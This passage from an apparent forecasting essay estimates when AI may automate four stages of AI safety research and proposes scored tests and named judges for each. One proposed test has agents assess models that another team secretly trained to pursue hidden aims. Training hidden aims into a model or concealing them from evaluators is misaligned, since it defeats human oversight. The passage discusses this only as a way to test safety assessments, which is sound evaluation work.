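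The dates agree fairly well, but all five methods rest on data from or about Anthropic, so an error in those data would move several dates at once. The group's recent record is also a reason for caution. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. Even the most aggressive forecast implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Those forecasts were too slow. The group's forecasts have moved so far in the three months since that they could move back.

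A superhuman AI researcher might also leave the last stages of alignment research to people. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar milestone, "parity", as the first point at which removing the AI systems would slow a field more than removing the people. Cotra points out that people will probably still be better at many important tasks at that point. Judging whether a new model is safe could easily be one of them, and a company that cared mainly about capabilities might not notice that people were still better at it.

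### A specimen forecast

The probabilities below are illustrative and show how to turn a ranking into numbers that someone can later score. They estimate whether AI will be able to do each of four stages by 31 December 2027. A laboratory would need a separate and probably later date for when it could rely on the work.

The calculation uses two scenarios. In the first, AI gains general research ability during 2027 and the stages fall nearly together. In the second, they continue to fall one at a time. If w is the chance of the first scenario, then

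P = w × P(if together) + (1 − w) × P(if one at a time)

Here w is 40%. The starting point is 50%, the middle of the AI Futures range for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The reduction to 40% allows for a deliberate slowdown, which that forecast excludes, and for the overlap between the forecast's methods.

| Stage | If together | If one at a time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and debugging training | 95% | 60% | 74% |
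| Designing the measure | 75% | 25% | 45% |
| Choosing the question | 70% | 10% | 34% |
| Judging whether a system is safe enough | 30% | 5% | 15% |

The 60% estimate for debugging is based on time horizons. If the trend that Kinniment and colleagues reported continues, the longest horizon will grow from 27 hours to about 350 by the end of 2027. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work, and dividing by 33 gives a horizon of about 11 hours for real debugging. The test uses faults that took engineers at least a working day to find, so agents would be close to the threshold.

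The 25% for designing the measure reflects the past year's progress on METR's evaluation-design task, which Newsroom America reported. Another year of similar progress might be enough, but AI has to match specialists to pass the test.

The five-feature rule gives choosing the question and designing the measure the same rank. The lower figure for choosing the question is based on Africa's classes, which put strategic judgement last, and on the companies' own plans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its September 2026 goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its target for an automated researcher is March 2028, after the forecast date. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

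A forecast also needs a test and a judge:

| Stage | Test | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Running and debugging training | Agents and experienced engineers get the same 30 faulty training runs, taken from a laboratory's records. The agents must repair at least as many in the same time. | An outside evaluator such as METR, which holds the list of faults |
| Designing the measure | Agents and specialists each design evaluations for 20 newly chosen concerns. Reviewers must want to use the agents' designs at least as often. | A panel from two independent institutes, who don't know who designed what |
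| Choosing the question | Agents and research leads each propose 20 projects, and a laboratory runs all 40. The agents' projects must yield at least as many findings worth building on. | Senior researchers from other laboratories, who don't know who proposed what |
| Judging whether a system is safe enough | Agents write full assessments of 12 models, some of which another team has secretly trained to pursue hidden aims. Their probabilities must have a better Brier score than an expert team's, with no serious omission in any assessment. | A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds the list of altered models |

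Judging safety gets only 30%, even if general ability arrives, because the last test requires twelve assessments without a serious omission. An agent with a 10% chance of a serious omission in each assessment would pass with a probability of 0.9^12, or 28%. Passing would show that the agent can judge the safety of models that people can alter and understand, but it would not show that the agent can judge systems far more capable than people.

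The test for choosing questions would have been very expensive a few years ago. Agents are now cheap enough to run the projects on both lists, so nobody has to guess how the rejected projects would have turned out. The agents have to submit their proposals by the forecast date, but the result may not be known until well into 2028.

Naming the judge in advance matters because informed people can interpret the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

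Readers who disagree with the 40% can substitute their own figure:

| Stage | w = 20% | w = 40% | w = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and debugging training | 67% | 74% | 85% |
| Designing the measure | 35% | 45% | 60% |
| Choosing the question | 22% | 34% | 52% |
| Judging whether a system is safe enough | 10% | 15% | 23% |

The forecast for debugging changes fairly little, while the one for choosing questions more than doubles. The four outcomes are also linked, so their probabilities shouldn't be multiplied. If designing measures and choosing questions are independent within each scenario, the chance that AI does both by the end of 2027 is about 23%, not the 15% that comes from multiplying 45% by 34%.

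### How such forecasts go wrong

The easiest mistake to make with figures like the 26% is to count use as automation. One sign of this mistake is that AI's share of the work keeps rising while people spend as many hours as before on each finished project. Cotra's milestones suggest a better check, which is to remove the people. In April, Cotra thought that if AI agents replaced everyone in AI research, progress would probably stop within weeks. A laboratory could run a small version of this test by leaving agents alone with one project for a month. If the results meet the usual standard, the forecasts for the stages involved should rise sharply. If the agents get stuck, even a 60% share of the work shouldn't raise those forecasts much.

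A forecaster can also mistake a benchmark for the task. Epoch AI calls this habit of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting". The sign of this mistake is that scores rise while staff still have to correct all of the models' output, as they did in the tests by Hong and colleagues. The number to watch is therefore how many tasks Epoch drops from its tests because it has handed them to AI. If it drops several that depend on judgement, the dates for the late stages should move earlier, and by much more than they would for an average score of 95% with nothing dropped.

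An old limit can look permanent when a forecaster repeats the reason for it without checking whether that reason still holds. Evaluations scored low on feedback in the June ranking partly because models "aren't fantastic at novel idea generation", which described models in the spring of 2026. If METR's staff began using an AI-designed evaluation in their regular work, a probability above 50% would be more reasonable than the specimen's 25% for designing measures.

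It can also be a mistake to assume that the current pace will last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Extrapolating from the rise in Claude's share from under 1% in February to 26% in August assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder than the ones Claude took over first, but the ranking implies that they are harder. If Claude's share levels off during the first half of 2027 while its benchmark scores keep rising, the 40% probability for the first scenario should fall.

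People also tend to think their own speciality is safe. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to replace surgeons decades before AI researchers. The June ranking's author disclosed a leaning towards governance, evaluations and field building, partly because they seemed like "safer bets", but may have chosen those fields because they ranked late, rather than ranking them late out of preference. A forecaster can test for this bias by asking specialists and informed outsiders to date the same stage. If the specialists consistently put their own work later, the outsiders' dates deserve more weight until there is direct evidence. A blind comparison in the specialists' own field would be better still. If evaluation designers start to prefer the agents' designs without knowing whose they are, they should bring forward the dates for their own work, even if it still feels safe.
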